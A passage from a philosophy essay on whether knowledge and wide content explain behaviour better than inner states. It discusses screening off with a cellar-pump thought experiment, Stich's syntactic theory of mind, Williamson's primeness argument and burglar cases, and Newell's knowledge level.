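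The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed a basic law close to the first step for what he called the knowledge level, which describes an agent by what it knows and wants and leaves out how it stores or processes any of this. He did not conclude that symbols are redundant. Interpretationists about the mind come closer to that conclusion. Botterill and Carruthers, who associate the view with Donald Davidson, describe it as holding that a believer is simply a creature whose behaviour we can successfully predict and explain by attributing beliefs and desires to it. If that is all there is to believing, an attribution can be true whatever is in the creature's head. Fodor traced a related attitude to American naturalists such as John Dewey and to the psychologist James Gibson, who thought psychologists should study how an organism interacts with its environment. Some in this tradition wanted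 to give up inner representations altogether.

Fodor's case of John looks like a counterexample to the argument from prediction. John wants to meet a girl who lives next door, but he thinks she lives in Latvia. Anyone who knows only that he wants to meet her, and where she lives, will wrongly expect him to knock on his neighbour's door. Fodor took this to show that we have to know how John represents her. A defender of the argument can answer that John doesn't *know* she lives next door, and that the knowledge-level description includes his ignorance. That description then gives the same prediction as one that includes his representation of her, and the same is true of many other supposed counterexamples.

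The multiplication that duck_master needed a calculator for is harder to handle this way. If duck_master knew the answer all along, as the relational definition implies, the third step is false, because people with and without calculators know the same thing but behave differently. If duck_master learned the answer from the calculator, then what people know depends on what they can work out in the time they have, which depends on how they store and process information. Knowledge is then defined partly by these internal processes.

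### Screening off, with two hundred pumps

Both arguments rely on screening off. Suppose A and B are two facts that might bear on an outcome O, and write P(O | A) for the probability of O given A. Then A screens off B from O if

> P(O | A and B) = P(O | A).

For example, a wave breaks and flattens a sandcastle. Breaking waves always produce surf, so if there had been no surf, the castle would still be standing. But Botterill and Carruthers point out that the wave flattened the castle, not the surf. Once we know that the wave broke over the castle, knowing about the surf doesn't help us predict whether the castle will survive.

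In the argument from duplicates, the inner state is supposed to screen off knowledge from behaviour. In the argument from prediction, knowledge is supposed to screen off the inner state. If both are right, and two inner states, v1 and v2, can each occur with either of two states of knowledge, k1 and k2, then behaviour depends on neither the inner state nor knowledge. If the inner state screens off knowledge, the behaviour is equally likely given v1 with k1 and v1 with k2, and equally likely given v2 with k1 and v2 with k2. If knowledge screens off the inner state, the behaviour is also equally likely given v1 with k2 and v2 with k2, so all four probabilities are equal.

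Anyone who thinks that a behaviour depends on at least one of the two must therefore reject one of the arguments for that behaviour. This conflict might be avoided in two ways. First, some combinations may never occur. For instance, if a bit were 1 exactly when a machine knew that its cellar was wet, the bit and the knowledge would each screen off the other, and no amount of counting could separate them. Second, the arguments may concern different outcomes, such as the movements of an arm and catching a train.

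The cellar pump shows how much depends on the choice of outcome. Imagine 200 of these machines, 100 with intact sensor wires and 100 with cut wires and a bit stuck at 1. In each group, 40 cellars are wet, with water deep enough to reach the sensor. The pump runs whenever the bit is 1, and a running pump removes any water. So the bit is 1 in 40 of the intact machines, all in wet cellars, and in all 100 of the cut ones. Those 40 intact machines know that their cellars are wet, while none of the cut ones do.

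| What we hold fixed | Outcome | Wired machines, which know | Cut machines, which don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bit is 1 | The pump runs | 40 of 40 | 100 of 100 |
| The bit is 1 | The pump removes water | 40 of 40 | 40 of 100 |
| The bit is 1 and the cellar is wet | The pump removes water | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Once we know the bit, learning whether the machine knows its cellar is wet doesn't help us predict whether its pump is running, just as Stich would expect. But the bit does not screen off knowledge from whether the pump is removing water. Given the bit alone, the probability that it is removing water is 80 in 140, or about 57%. This rises to 100% if we learn that the machine knows its cellar is wet, and falls to 40% if we learn that it doesn't.

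The last row gives the internalist's answer. Knowledge helped only because it implied that the cellar was wet. Once the bit and the water are given as separate facts, knowledge again adds nothing. Botterill and Carruthers argue the same way against Christopher Peacocke, who claimed that wide content explains the relational features of a movement. Suppose I point at a person in the garden to draw your attention to him. If he had been standing elsewhere, I would have pointed there instead, so the explanation must show why I pointed *at him*, not why I pointed north. Peacocke thought that only a thought about that very person could do this. Botterill and Carruthers instead use a narrow content, which represents someone in a certain direction, and the separate fact that this man is causing my experience. The psychological part of their explanation stays the same if I am looking at the man's identical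 twin or hallucinating, whereas Peacocke needs a different thought for each case.

A defender of autonomy might refuse to explain the removal of water, and Fodor would have some sympathy. When Elizabeth Bennet is rude to Darcy, nobody expects psychology to explain her act as an insult to the man she will eventually marry. But people act to bring about changes in the world, and the pump is for clearing a cellar. If only bare movements count as behaviour, the argument from duplicates succeeds by stipulation. Botterill and Carruthers admit this of one popular version, in which the premise is that Oscar and his double behave in the same way and the conclusion is that their behaviour needs the same explanation.

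The pumps also raise a problem for the argument from prediction. Of the 160 machines that do not know their cellars are wet, 60 wired ones with the bit at 0 and the 100 cut ones, 100 are running. If we knew only that a machine lacked this knowledge, we would give it a 62.5% chance of running, but by looking at the bit we could tell whether it was. So knowledge does not screen off the inner state either. A defender would need to add something like belief to the description, so that the cut machines count as treating their cellars as wet.

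These results also depend on counting the control circuit as the inside of the machine and the sensor wire as part of its surroundings. If the wire counts as internal, the wired and cut machines are not duplicates, and complete descriptions of their insides would differ.

### Stich's psychology without content

If content is redundant, psychologists need some other way to classify inner states. Stich proposed one, the syntactic theory of mind, in his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. A theorist begins with a set of abstract objects with a grammatical structure, such as the formulas of a logical system. She then supposes that each person's brain states can be matched with these formulas, though a given formula may go with quite different brain states in different people. Finally, she states her psychological laws in terms of the formulas, without having to say what the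 formulas are about. One law might be that anyone who has a belief matched with "if P then Q" and another matched with "P" tends to form one matched with "Q".

A brain state's syntax depends on how the state interacts with other states. It counts as a conditional, for example, because of those interactions, so nobody could discover its syntax by examining it in isolation, as they could the shape of an ink mark. Stich distinguishes two standards for deciding whether states in two people have the same syntax. "Skinny" syntax depends only on how states interact with one another. "Fat" syntax, which he prefers, also depends on the stimuli that produce them and the behaviour they lead to.

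Narrow content is the obvious rival, since duplicates share that too. Many critics complained that nobody can say what a narrow content is. Stich answered them with a simple recipe, on which everyone who believes that p, along with all their duplicates, counts as believing [p], where the brackets mark narrow content. The results can be odd, though Stich thought this harmless. If a man has heard only that pots are made of aluminium, and his duplicate lives where people use the word "aluminium" for molybdenum, each of them believes both [pots are made of aluminium] and [pots are made of molybdenum].

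Stich himself objects that narrow content is too coarse. Suppose a trusted friend tells Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there is a fat cat in the room, and another friend tells Stich the same. Both come to believe it, so their beliefs have the same wide content and, by the recipe, the same narrow content. But Stich, unlike Keller, could also have acquired this belief by seeing or hearing a cat. Their beliefs have different fat syntax, and a law about how people come to believe that a cat is present may hold for one and not the other. Narrow content also inherits a fault that Stich finds in ordinary content. As Marras explains in discussing the 1983 book, Stich thought that everyday descriptions of belief are irremediably vague and vary with context and observer.

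A coarse classification can also be an advantage. People who believe that a building is on fire, and who want to live, generally leave it, whether they smelled smoke, heard an alarm or felt someone spell "fire" into their palm. A theory that puts Keller's belief and Stich's into different types has to state this as two laws and treat their similarity as a coincidence. Egan (1989), who later treated content as a gloss that theorists put on a mechanism, denied that syntactic theories can capture generalisations that content-based theories miss. She also argued that syntactic theories seem unable to explain a large class of regularities in behaviour that content-based theories explain easily.

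Stich could loosen his standard so that Keller's belief and his own count as similar enough. Aydede (1993), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, argues that Stich would then lose his advantage. Stich decides whether two states have the same syntax by comparing their causal roles, which is also how many theorists decide whether they have the same narrow content. Hardly any two people reason alike in every respect, so a strict standard gives almost everyone different syntax, while a loose one relies on the vague judgements of similarity that Stich objected to. When a colleague suggested a finer way to define narrow content, Stich himself answered that only duplicates might then have thoughts in common, and fat syntax runs the same risk.

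Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, objects that the theory fits only part of the mind. Some mental processes lead from one thought to another, while others lead from the senses to thoughts or from thoughts to action. Devitt argues that syntax is enough to explain how someone infers Q from P and "if P then Q". But it can't explain why seeing an echidna leads to a thought about echidnas rather than platypuses, because syntax, as Devitt understands it, consists only of relations between representations. Explaining that requires a property that links the representation to echidna-like stimuli. Devitt calls this property narrow meaning, and duplicates would share it.

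This refutes a theory based on skinny syntax. Fat syntax already includes links to stimuli and behaviour, so Devitt and Stich still disagree largely about whether to call those links "meaning". That matters less than the limits of the argument from duplicates, which, even if every step is sound, rules out only the properties that duplicates can fail to share. Stich needs a further argument to show that the remaining properties aren't content, and he says he is not sure what would show whether narrow content is really content.

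### Defences of wide content

Fodor replied to Stich that laws and mechanisms belong to different levels. Tall parents tend to have tall children, but the mechanism works through genes, which are not themselves tall. Psychological laws could likewise be about content even if the mechanism works on syntax. Devitt warns that appealing to levels makes it too easy to defend any folk belief. He says the higher level must explain something the lower one doesn't, and must depend on the lower one in some definite way. Wide content has particular trouble meeting the second requirement because it depends partly on things outside the brain, such as lakes and dictionaries.

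Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offer a way to meet both. Suppose the water in a sealed flask boils and the glass cracks. A particular molecule struck the glass at the weak point, but the boiling also explains the crack, because it ensured that some molecule would strike hard enough. Jackson and Pettit call this a programme explanation, since a computer program can likewise ensure that something happens without doing the physical work. Knowledge can explain the pump's behaviour in the same way. If a machine knows that its cellar is wet, there is water to remove and some inner state to start the motor, whether that state is an electronic bit or a mechanical latch. Someone who wants to know which cellars will be dry by morning learns more from this explanation than from a list of circuits.

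The defence gives wide content a real but modest role in explanations. Figdor (2008), in *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, counts the defence among the views that give content only second-class causal powers. The defence also does not refute the internalist's answer that a narrow state, together with the facts about the cellar, would ensure the same result.

Fred Dretske distinguishes what triggers a piece of behaviour from what he calls its structuring cause. For example, rising water may trigger a pump by switching a bit, but the bit controls the pump rather than a lamp because somebody wired it that way, and they did so because the bit indicates water. In animals, learning can set up such connections. Suppose a jay gets sick after eating a monarch butterfly and afterwards avoids anything that looks like one. A state of its visual system has come to control what it eats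 because that state indicated monarchs. So what the state indicates helps to explain why it causes what it does.

Botterill and Carruthers raise two objections to Dretske. Thoughts about water have served people well because water is drinkable, but XYZ is drinkable too, so this history gives no special role to H2O. And a man who thinks "that cat is dangerous" about a cat he has never seen before has no history with that cat for Dretske to appeal to. Dretske also answers a different question from the one Stich raised in the argument from duplicates. Stich asked what the jay's present state does, and an exact copy of the jay, put together by chance this morning, would avoid the same butterflies without ever having been sick. Dretske explains how the jay came to be wired as it is, and a defender can fairly say that this question also belongs to psychology.

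Stephen Yablo's defence rests on the idea that causes should be proportional to their effects. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough for the peck but more specific than necessary, since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red. Its being red includes only what the peck required, so Yablo counts the redness as the cause. This is a good answer to Kim, because the exact pattern of nerve signals behind an action usually includes far more detail than the action needed. A mental state that many patterns could realise may therefore be the better candidate for the cause.

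Yablo has also used proportionality to defend wide content, but it is less effective against Stich. If the effect is that the pump runs, the bit is proportional to it and knowledge includes too much, because the pump would have run even with its wire cut. If the effect is that the pump removes water, the bit alone includes too little, but knowledge still includes too much, because a pump with a cut wire also removes water from a wet cellar. The pair of facts that the bit is 1 and the cellar is wet fits best, and that pair is what the internalist proposed. To do better, a defender of wide content or knowledge needs an effect that would not have happened if those separate facts had held without the wide content or knowledge.

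Figdor questions whether brains have the purely internal structure that the argument from duplicates assumes. A penny's shape is intrinsic because it depends on the penny alone. Figdor replies that a brain's structure may not be intrinsic, and that if it isn't, wide content might supervene on it.

Figdor's first reason comes from chemistry. The ball-and-stick model gives each nucleus in a molecule a fixed place, so in a spinning molecule a carbon nucleus at the centre moves differently from one at the edge. But quantum mechanics treats identical particles as interchangeable. Some theoretical chemists reconcile the two by holding that such differences arise only when a molecule interacts with its surroundings, in which case a molecule alone in an empty universe would not have that structure. Chemists have not settled whether a molecule's structure depends on its surroundings in this way, and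 Figdor argues that nobody can settle the equivalent question for neurons in advance. Her other reason is that neuroscientists already identify parts of the brain partly by what they do, such as an area for motion and one for faces. These categories come from ordinary psychology, which is at least partly wide.

Neither reason extends to Oscar's case. A molecule that needs some surroundings to have a structure does not need a particular planet's lakes, and the fields around Oscar's brain could be the same as those around his double's. As for the face area, Botterill and Carruthers's chair example shows that people can classify a thing by its relations even when those relations don't affect what it does. Figdor claims only that the computational picture is compatible with wide content being a cause, and leaves scientists to find out whether it is. For her reply to help with Twin Earth, they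 would have to discover that H2O in the lakes gives Oscar's brain a structure that his double's lacks, and that this structure changes what he does.

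## Whether knowledge explains action better than belief

If we watch the cellar pumps for longer, we can predict which machines will stop from knowledge but not from the bit and the water. Every machine whose bit is 1 and whose cellar is wet removes water, but once the cellars are dry, only the machines with intact wires switch off.

Williamson thinks that many explanations of human action work like this, because most actions take time. A thirsty walker who sees a pond reaches it by keeping it in sight and correcting her course. If a mirage had put her in the same inner state, and there happened to be a real pond behind her, she would have had no view of the pond to guide her. Williamson argues that neither knowing nor believing divides into an inner and an outer part, and that knowing sometimes predicts an action better than believing does, even when the belief is true.

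### Tigers and schmigers

Williamson calls a condition narrow if a person's internal physical state settles whether she meets it, and environmental if the physical state of her surroundings does. A composite condition consists of a narrow one and an environmental one joined by "and". Every other condition is prime. An internalist would like truly believing that it is raining, for example, to be composite, with the belief inside and the rain outside. Williamson tests such claims as follows:

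1. Suppose that C is composite, so that C holds exactly when a narrow condition N and an environmental condition E both hold.
2. Take two cases, α and β, in which C holds. Then N holds in α and E holds in β.
3. Construct a third case, γ, in which the person is internally just as she is in α and her surroundings are just as they are in β.
4. N holds in γ, because N depends only on what is inside her. E holds in γ, because E depends only on what is outside.
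5. So C holds in γ.

If C fails in γ, C cannot be composite. Williamson's main example uses schmigers, which look exactly like tigers but belong to another species. In each case, a traveller has met both animals, has completely forgotten one set of meetings, and believes that the animals she remembers growl.

| Case | Tigers live in | Schmigers live in | She remembers | She believes that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
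| α | Mountains | Jungle | Mountains | Tigers growl |
| β | Jungle | Mountains | Jungle | Tigers growl |
| γ | Jungle | Mountains | Mountains | Schmigers growl |

In γ, the traveller is in the same inner state as in α, but the animals she met in the mountains were schmigers. She doesn't believe that tigers growl, so believing that they do is a prime condition.

A similar example applies to knowledge. Smith and Brown both tell a voter that an election was rigged. In case α, she trusts only Smith, and only Smith is trustworthy. In case β, she trusts only Brown, and only Brown is trustworthy. In case γ, she trusts only Smith, but only Brown is trustworthy. In all three cases she believes that the election was rigged, but she knows it only in α and β.

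An internalist can't avoid this argument by choosing a different N and E, as the lecture notes *Williamson’s proof of the primeness of mental states* (2004) explain. The strongest narrow condition that follows from believing that tigers growl is being an exact duplicate of somebody who believes it. The strongest environmental condition is having surroundings exactly like those of somebody who believes it. If the belief were composite, anyone who met both conditions would have it, but the traveller in γ meets both and lacks it.

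The proof assumes that the internal state from one case can be combined with the surroundings from another. This may not always be physically possible, for instance if a person's past surroundings determine her present internal state. Williamson answers that his opponents need the same assumption, since they combine one person's internal state with another's surroundings when they say that Oscar would do on Twin Earth whatever his double does there. Ruben, in *Prime Cuts and the Method of Recombination*, also objects to this part of the proof, arguing that it shifts between more and less specific descriptions of the conditions.

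A more damaging reply accepts that belief is prime. Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, go back to Fodor's account of belief, which for the traveller says:

> There is an inner representation S such that S is in her belief box and S means that tigers growl.

Both halves of Fodor's account concern the same sentence, S. Suppose the traveller has one inner word for the animals in the mountains and another for those in the jungle. In γ, her belief box contains a sentence with the mountain word, which means schmigers, but no sentence with the jungle word, which means tigers. Fodor's account gives the right answer here, and it doesn't require the two halves to vary independently.

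Having a winning lottery ticket is prime for the same reason. Someone who holds ticket 17 when 17 wins has a winning ticket, and so does someone who holds ticket 42 when 42 wins, but someone who holds ticket 17 when 42 wins does not. This doesn't show that there is more to a winning ticket than the number on it, the number that won and the match between them. Williamson's proof shows that an inner part and an outer part are not enough by themselves, but it doesn't rule out an account that adds a link between them.

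Williamson accepts that his proof does not refute accounts with linked parts. He replies that the inner part must still be good enough to explain action, and he doubts that it is. In the pumps, the link is the sensor wire. If we know about the bit, the water and the wire, we can predict which machines will switch off without mentioning knowledge. "Knows" is still more general, because it applies equally to machines that detect water with floats or gauges. "She had the winning ticket" likewise explains why a woman is rich without giving the number. This advantage doesn't depend on knowledge being prime. *Primeness, Internalism, Explanation* (2009) argues that knowing is composite but still has a distinctive role in explaining behaviour.

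### The burglar

A burglar spends a whole night ransacking a house, even though staying so long risks discovery. Williamson thinks a good explanation is that he knew, when he went in, that there was a diamond in the house. It would be a worse explanation to say only that he had a true belief that there was one. He might have believed it because somebody told him that the diamond was under the bed, when it was really in a drawer. After looking under the bed, he would probably have given up his true belief that the house contained a diamond and gone home. Plato similarly argued that a true belief about the road to Larissa gets a traveller there as well as knowledge does, but that he is more likely to lose the belief on the way.

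Drayson, in *Extended minds and prime mental conditions*, separates two standards for judging such explanations. An explanation is more accurate the more probable the action is, given the state meant to explain it. It is more general the less often the action happens without that state. If a man has food poisoning, "he ate undercooked chicken" is more accurate than "it was something he ate". It is also more general than one that also lists the beans, beets and bacon he ate with the chicken, because he would have been ill without them.

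Imagine 400 burglars, 100 in each of four groups. Of those who know there is a diamond in the house, 90 search all night, compared with 40 of those who believe it truly without knowing it, 30 of those who believe it falsely, and 5 of those who don't believe it.

| State on entering | Accuracy: share with the state who search all night | Generality: share without it who search all night (lower is better) | Correlation with searching |
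|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | 90% | 25% | 0.57 |
| Believes truly, with or without knowing | 65% | 17.5% | 0.48 |
| Believes, truly or falsely | 53% | 5% | 0.43 |

On these figures, knowledge is the most accurate explanation and belief is the most general. Williamson judges explanations partly by correlation, which reflects both accuracy and generality, and here knowledge has the highest correlation. The figures are invented, and different ones could change the order. Magnus and Cohen note that Williamson's own numerical example is also schematic. Williamson's argument needs only some realistic cases in which knowledge makes an action much more likely than true belief without knowledge does.

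An internalist could try to match the accuracy of an explanation that cites knowledge by giving a complete physical description of the burglar and everything around him. Williamson objects that most of this description would be irrelevant. In Drayson's illustration, it would include the nerves that control the burglar's eye movements and the way the diamond bends light, though he would have searched just as long if these had been different. Drayson says we should normally prefer the more general of two equally accurate explanations, and here that is the one that cites knowledge. This is a good answer to an internalist who offers only the complete description, but Williamson's critics offer simpler explanations.

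### Beliefs that last

Another of Williamson's cases concerns a visitor who knocks while the householder hides inside. If he knows that the householder is in, he will probably take offence when nobody answers. If he only believes it truly, he may decide that he was wrong. Magnus and Cohen accept that knowledge makes some difference here, because a visitor without it may notice a flaw in his reasoning when he thinks again. Where K means that he knew on arrival and B means that he believed truly without knowing, they write in effect:

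> P(he still believes | no answer, he thinks again, K) > P(he still believes | no answer, he thinks again, B).

But a visitor who still believes it will be equally offended either way. In the terms used for the pumps, his later belief screens off his earlier knowledge from his taking offence. Magnus and Cohen therefore replace knowledge with true belief that will survive scrutiny, which they think explains the visitor's reaction just as well. They treat another of Williamson's examples the same way. A celebrity kills someone in front of several witnesses and then hunts down those who know that she did it. They say a witness whose testimony will hold up in court endangers her whether or not he knows that she did it.

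In *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, Logins suspects that this reintroduces knowledge under another name. If "will survive scrutiny" means that the belief is stubborn, the phrase doesn't fit the cases, since many people know things without being stubborn about them. If it means that the belief would withstand whatever future inquiry turned up, Logins thinks the phrase may just describe knowledge.

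On a more modest reading, the belief need only withstand the scrutiny it actually gets. Suppose a liar tells a burglar that the diamond is under the bed, and the burglar is so busy with the drawers that he never reaches the bedroom. His true belief that the diamond is in the house lasts all night without being knowledge. A second burglar knows the diamond is in the house but finds a forged receipt showing that the owner has sold it, so he stops believing and leaves. Lasting belief therefore neither requires knowledge nor follows from it, and in both cases the burglar searches only as long as he believes. On this reading, Magnus and Cohen's explanation does not covertly rely on knowledge.

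Their description does mention the future, but they reply that the scrutiny comes before the visitor takes offence, and that whatever will make his belief last is already present when he knocks. For the burglar, this would include the premises his belief rests on and what he will find in the house. Williamson predicts that anyone who tries to state such factors in general terms will repeat the long history of failed definitions of knowledge. For example, requiring that the belief rest on no false premise is not enough, because misleading evidence in the house may still destroy it.

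The comparison with definitions is not quite fair, however. A definition of knowledge has to be right about every conceivable case, including the man with the stopped clock, whereas an explanation of long searches only has to identify what makes beliefs last, and beliefs can last without being knowledge. Williamson is right that for any substitute we can invent a case in which knowledge predicts better. But the substitute predicts better in the case of the burglar who never reaches the bedroom, so inventing cases one at a time cannot show that knowledge is indispensable.

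Kipper (2018), in *Acting on true belief*, proposes a simpler substitute, which is that the burglar believed there was a diamond when he went in and kept believing it all night. Suppose that, among the 400 burglars, those who keep the belief are exactly the 160 believers who search all night, so that accuracy is 100%. Only 5 of the remaining 240 burglars, or about 2%, search all night, so lasting belief is also more general than any state in the table. Knowledge that lasted all night would do worse, because if somebody quietly took the diamond away at midnight, the burglar would stop knowing that it was there but would go on searching.

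Logins objects that Kipper has found a correlation, not a cause. A man who digests his lunch throughout an afternoon walk isn't walking because he is digesting. The analogy is weak, because if something changed the burglar's mind at two in the morning he would leave, whereas the man could stop digesting and walk on. Logins's better objection is that Kipper's reasoning would make every earlier state dispensable, including the belief the burglar had when he entered, yet people often explain what someone did by what he believed or intended beforehand. Likewise, a spark can cause a house to burn down even though, once we know that the curtains caught fire, knowing about the spark doesn't help us predict whether the house will burn.

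So Williamson and Kipper are partly answering different questions. Williamson asked which features of the burglar's situation when he entered led to his long search. Kipper grants that knowledge explains action better than belief does if we consider only facts from before the action, but denies that this makes knowledge a mental state. If knowledge is like the spark, it keeps the burglar searching by making his belief last. It remains to be shown that knowledge makes the belief last, rather than the good evidence that usually comes with knowledge.

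Logins offers an argument that knowledge explains a burglar's persistence better than true belief does. He imagines a series of burglars who know about the diamond and then find modest evidence against it, such as an empty safe. In a matching series, the burglars believe truly without knowing. Logins expects more of the knowers to keep their belief. But he also suggests that the others might lack knowledge only because the way they formed their belief could easily have made it false. Suppose two burglars heard about the diamond from equally convincing informants, one honest and the other a habitual liar who happened to tell the truth. An empty safe should discourage both burglars equally. If knowers generally persist longer, the likelier reason is that they generally have better evidence, and someone who explains action by belief can give the same explanation.

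### Taking the knowledge away

Molyneux (2007), in *Primeness, Internalism and Explanatory Generality*, argues that broad states such as knowing, which depend on the surroundings, have no causal influence on behaviour. Logins reports two of his variations on the burglar case. In one, an exact physical duplicate replaces the burglar just before he reaches the house. The duplicate has never had anything to do with the house, so he has no thoughts about that particular house and doesn't know that it contains a diamond. In the other, somebody removes the diamond just before the burglar arrives. Molyneux expects all three men to ransack the house all night, though only the original burglar knows that there is a diamond inside. An explanation that cites their shared inner state covers all three, so it is more general than one that cites knowledge.

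Logins replies that knowledge can explain some long searches without explaining all of them. He is right that a good explanation needn't cover every similar case. Undercooked chicken can explain one man's illness even if others fall ill from oysters. But removing the diamond takes away the same burglar's knowledge without changing anything inside him, and he still searches just as long. If anything, he might search longer, since he can no longer find the diamond and leave.

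Other ways of taking away his knowledge do shorten the search. If he had heard only the false story about the bed, he might have given up by midnight. But if his informant had been a liar who happened to be right, he would have gone on till morning. Losing the knowledge shortens the search when something he finds in the house changes his mind. So the length of the search depends on his evidence and on what he finds, and "he knew" summarises a favourable combination of the two. This summary is useful for predicting at ten in the evening what he will do that night, before anyone can say what he will find.

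Knowledge has a stronger claim when we are explaining a success. Williamson points out that "he dug up the treasure because he believed it was under the tree" leaves open whether there was any treasure there. Adding that the belief was true settles that, but Gibbons (2001), in *Knowledge in Action*, argues that this isn't always enough. He distinguishes intentional actions from mere attempts and claims that knowledge is as indispensable to explaining them as belief and desire are. Suppose a burglar dials a safe's combination at random and the door opens. He meant to open it and succeeded, but only by luck, whereas someone who knew the combination would have opened it intentionally. If opening a safe intentionally requires knowing how to open it, knowledge helps to explain why the action was intentional. An internalist can answer that we have built knowledge into our description of the outcome,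 since the movements of the hand and the door could be the same in both cases. But counting only bare movements as behaviour is a similar stipulation in the internalist's favour. Which description a psychologist should use depends on what she wants to explain.

Logins extends the case for knowledge to emotions. The visitor at the door takes offence, which is a reaction rather than an action. Normally, he can be angry that someone is hiding from him only if someone is, which explains why truth matters to how we describe his anger. But a visitor who only guessed that the householder was in will be just as angry if he keeps his true belief when no one answers.

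### How people attribute knowledge

People seem to find it natural to explain what others do by what they know. Nagel (2011), in *Knowledge as a mental state*, observes that psychologists routinely list knowledge among the mental states, alongside belief and desire, while most philosophers leave it out. Philosophers generally suppose that we understand others through their beliefs, and that to see someone as knowing something is to see her as having a belief that meets further conditions. Nagel argues from work on children and other animals that attributing knowledge is more basic, since the ability to attribute mere belief seems harder to acquire and to use.

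In a common test of whether children understand false belief, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the child has to say where the owner will look. Nagel (2020) points out that the owner falsely believes the object is where she recently knew it to be, so a child could work out the belief from the earlier knowledge. Nagel adds that some creatures attribute knowledge but not belief, while none seem to do the reverse.

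Adults show something similar. Logins describes experiments by John Turri in which participants read about a woman called Laurie and judged whether she knew that Josh was in the apartment, whether she believed it, and whether she would say so. Their predictions of what she would say correlated more strongly with their judgements about her knowledge than with those about her belief. In another experiment, participants predicted behaviour faster from knowledge than from belief.

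The developmental evidence is mixed. *There's more to consider than knowledge and belief* (2021) points to many cases in which belief appears to come before knowledge as children develop. Logins also reports that Aidan McGlynn doubts whether the data as a whole show that children acquire the concept of knowledge first. McGlynn thinks supporters of that view interpret success with knowledge too generously and success with false belief too cautiously.

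But even if everyone found knowledge easier to attribute, that would be a fact about the people attributing it. Turri measured what participants expected Laurie to say, not what people in her position say or why. Logins tentatively suggests that knowledge explains some actions better because it is more basic in our everyday understanding of minds, but he allows that this may show only why it seems to explain them better. Knowledge could also be easier to attribute without causing anything, because an observer can often tell what someone knows by checking what is in front of that person, whereas attributing a false belief means keeping track of a situation that no longer exists.

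Nagel compares the feeling that mental states must lie inside people to a common illusion about physics, that a falling object carries its own inner impetus. She uses the comparison against internalists, because people judge what others know partly by where those others are looking, and so by their relation to their surroundings. But the comparison also shows that a natural way of thinking about causes can be wrong. To test whether knowledge causes action, psychologists would have to vary whether subjects know something while holding constant their evidence and what they later discover.

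## Representations as what realises knowledge

Psychologists can hardly remove a person's knowledge without also changing her evidence, but a programmer can easily run an equally useful test by changing how a machine stores what it knows without changing what it knows. The result bears on both redundancy arguments, which treat knowledge and inner states as rivals. Many computer scientists reject that assumption and hold that an agent's inner states are its knowledge described at a lower level, much as changing voltages in a chip are a running program described at a lower level.

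### Newell's extra level

Allen Newell set out this view in August 1980, in the first presidential address of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Two colleagues had recently sent researchers a questionnaire about representing knowledge in machines, and the roughly 80 replies showed no agreement on any substantive question. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell started with the word "knowledge", which people in his field used loosely for "whatever it is that a representation has".

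Engineers describe the same computer at several levels. The lowest level is electronic devices, followed by circuits and then logic gates that work on bits. The program level, which Newell calls the symbol level, comes next, and there the machine works on expressions such as names and lists. People can work at one level without knowing much about the one below, as most programmers do, but everything at a given level can be built from parts at the level below. Newell hypothesises that there is one more level directly above the symbol level.

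At this knowledge level, the system is an agent with a body that can act, a set of goals and some knowledge. It follows one law, the principle of rationality, from which the argument from prediction began: if an agent knows that an action will bring about one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell adds that if several actions would do, all are acceptable, and that an agent with two goals prefers an action that serves both. Suppose a walker wants to buy bread and catch a train, and knows that three streets lead to the station and one of them has a bakery. She takes the street with the bakery. This description leaves out how she stores what she knows about the streets.

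Newell then defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the agent's behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. The observer needs no theory of how the agent works inside. She can imagine having its goals in its surroundings and work out what she would do.

This sounds like interpretationism about belief. Newell says that he and Dennett are trying to characterise the same class of systems, but that Dennett makes the levels depend on the observer. Newell thinks the levels are real because a level's description can't be applied to just anything. An arbitrary electronic circuit, for example, has no description in terms of bits. In *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, Young and West (2018) stress that Newell's levels are meant to be real, unlike those of the vision scientist David Marr, which they take to be ways of asking questions about a system.

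If the knowledge level is real, something at the symbol level has to realise it. Newell calls this the representation, and it includes both the data structures and the processes that use them. A list of names in a machine's memory does nothing by itself. The machine needs a process to search the list, and others to act on the results, before it behaves as if it knew anything.

Newell's "knowledge" is not factive, however. He grants that philosophers would say AI deals only in belief systems, because AI treats all knowledge as liable to error. If a woman changes her telephone number, a machine that still stores the old one loses no knowledge in Newell's sense, but in Williamson's sense it no longer knows her number. So data structures and processes can realise ordinary knowledge only with the right conditions in the world outside them, just as the pump's bit needed a sound sensor wire. We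 can set this aside for now by supposing that everything the machines below store is true and stays true.

### Why there has to be a lower level

Newell asks how many things a good chess player knows about a single position. The player knows whether the queen can take the pawn now, whether it can do so next move, and whether it could if the bishop moved or the rook were ever taken. The list has no obvious end, and any item on it might affect what the player does. A table pairing every such fact with the right action would be infinite. An agent is finite, so it must produce most of its knowledge when it needs it, by running a process on a limited stock of data.

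Newell considers the objection that a chess position is finite too. He answers that an observer who knows nothing about the player's processing cannot say in advance where the list will stop. This shows that the observer's foresight is limited, but not that the player's knowledge is infinite. The player will consider only finitely many questions in her lifetime. But the argument doesn't need infinity. A schoolchild could never memorise the products of all 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, yet she can work out any of them from a hundred single-digit products, a hundred single-digit sums and a procedure for carrying.

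Newell's other reason is that the knowledge level often fails to predict what an agent does. He illustrates this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king sentences his daughter's lover to open one of two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful woman whom he will have to marry. The princess learns which is which and that the woman is her chief rival. She signals to her lover which door to open, and he opens it. Stockton ends by asking which door it was.

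Even a complete list of what the princess knew and wanted might not determine what she would do. She wanted her lover to live and her rival not to have him, but no action served both goals. We could add that she preferred one outcome, but Newell objects that if we list a preference for every possible choice, we are no longer deriving her actions from what she knows about how to reach her goals.

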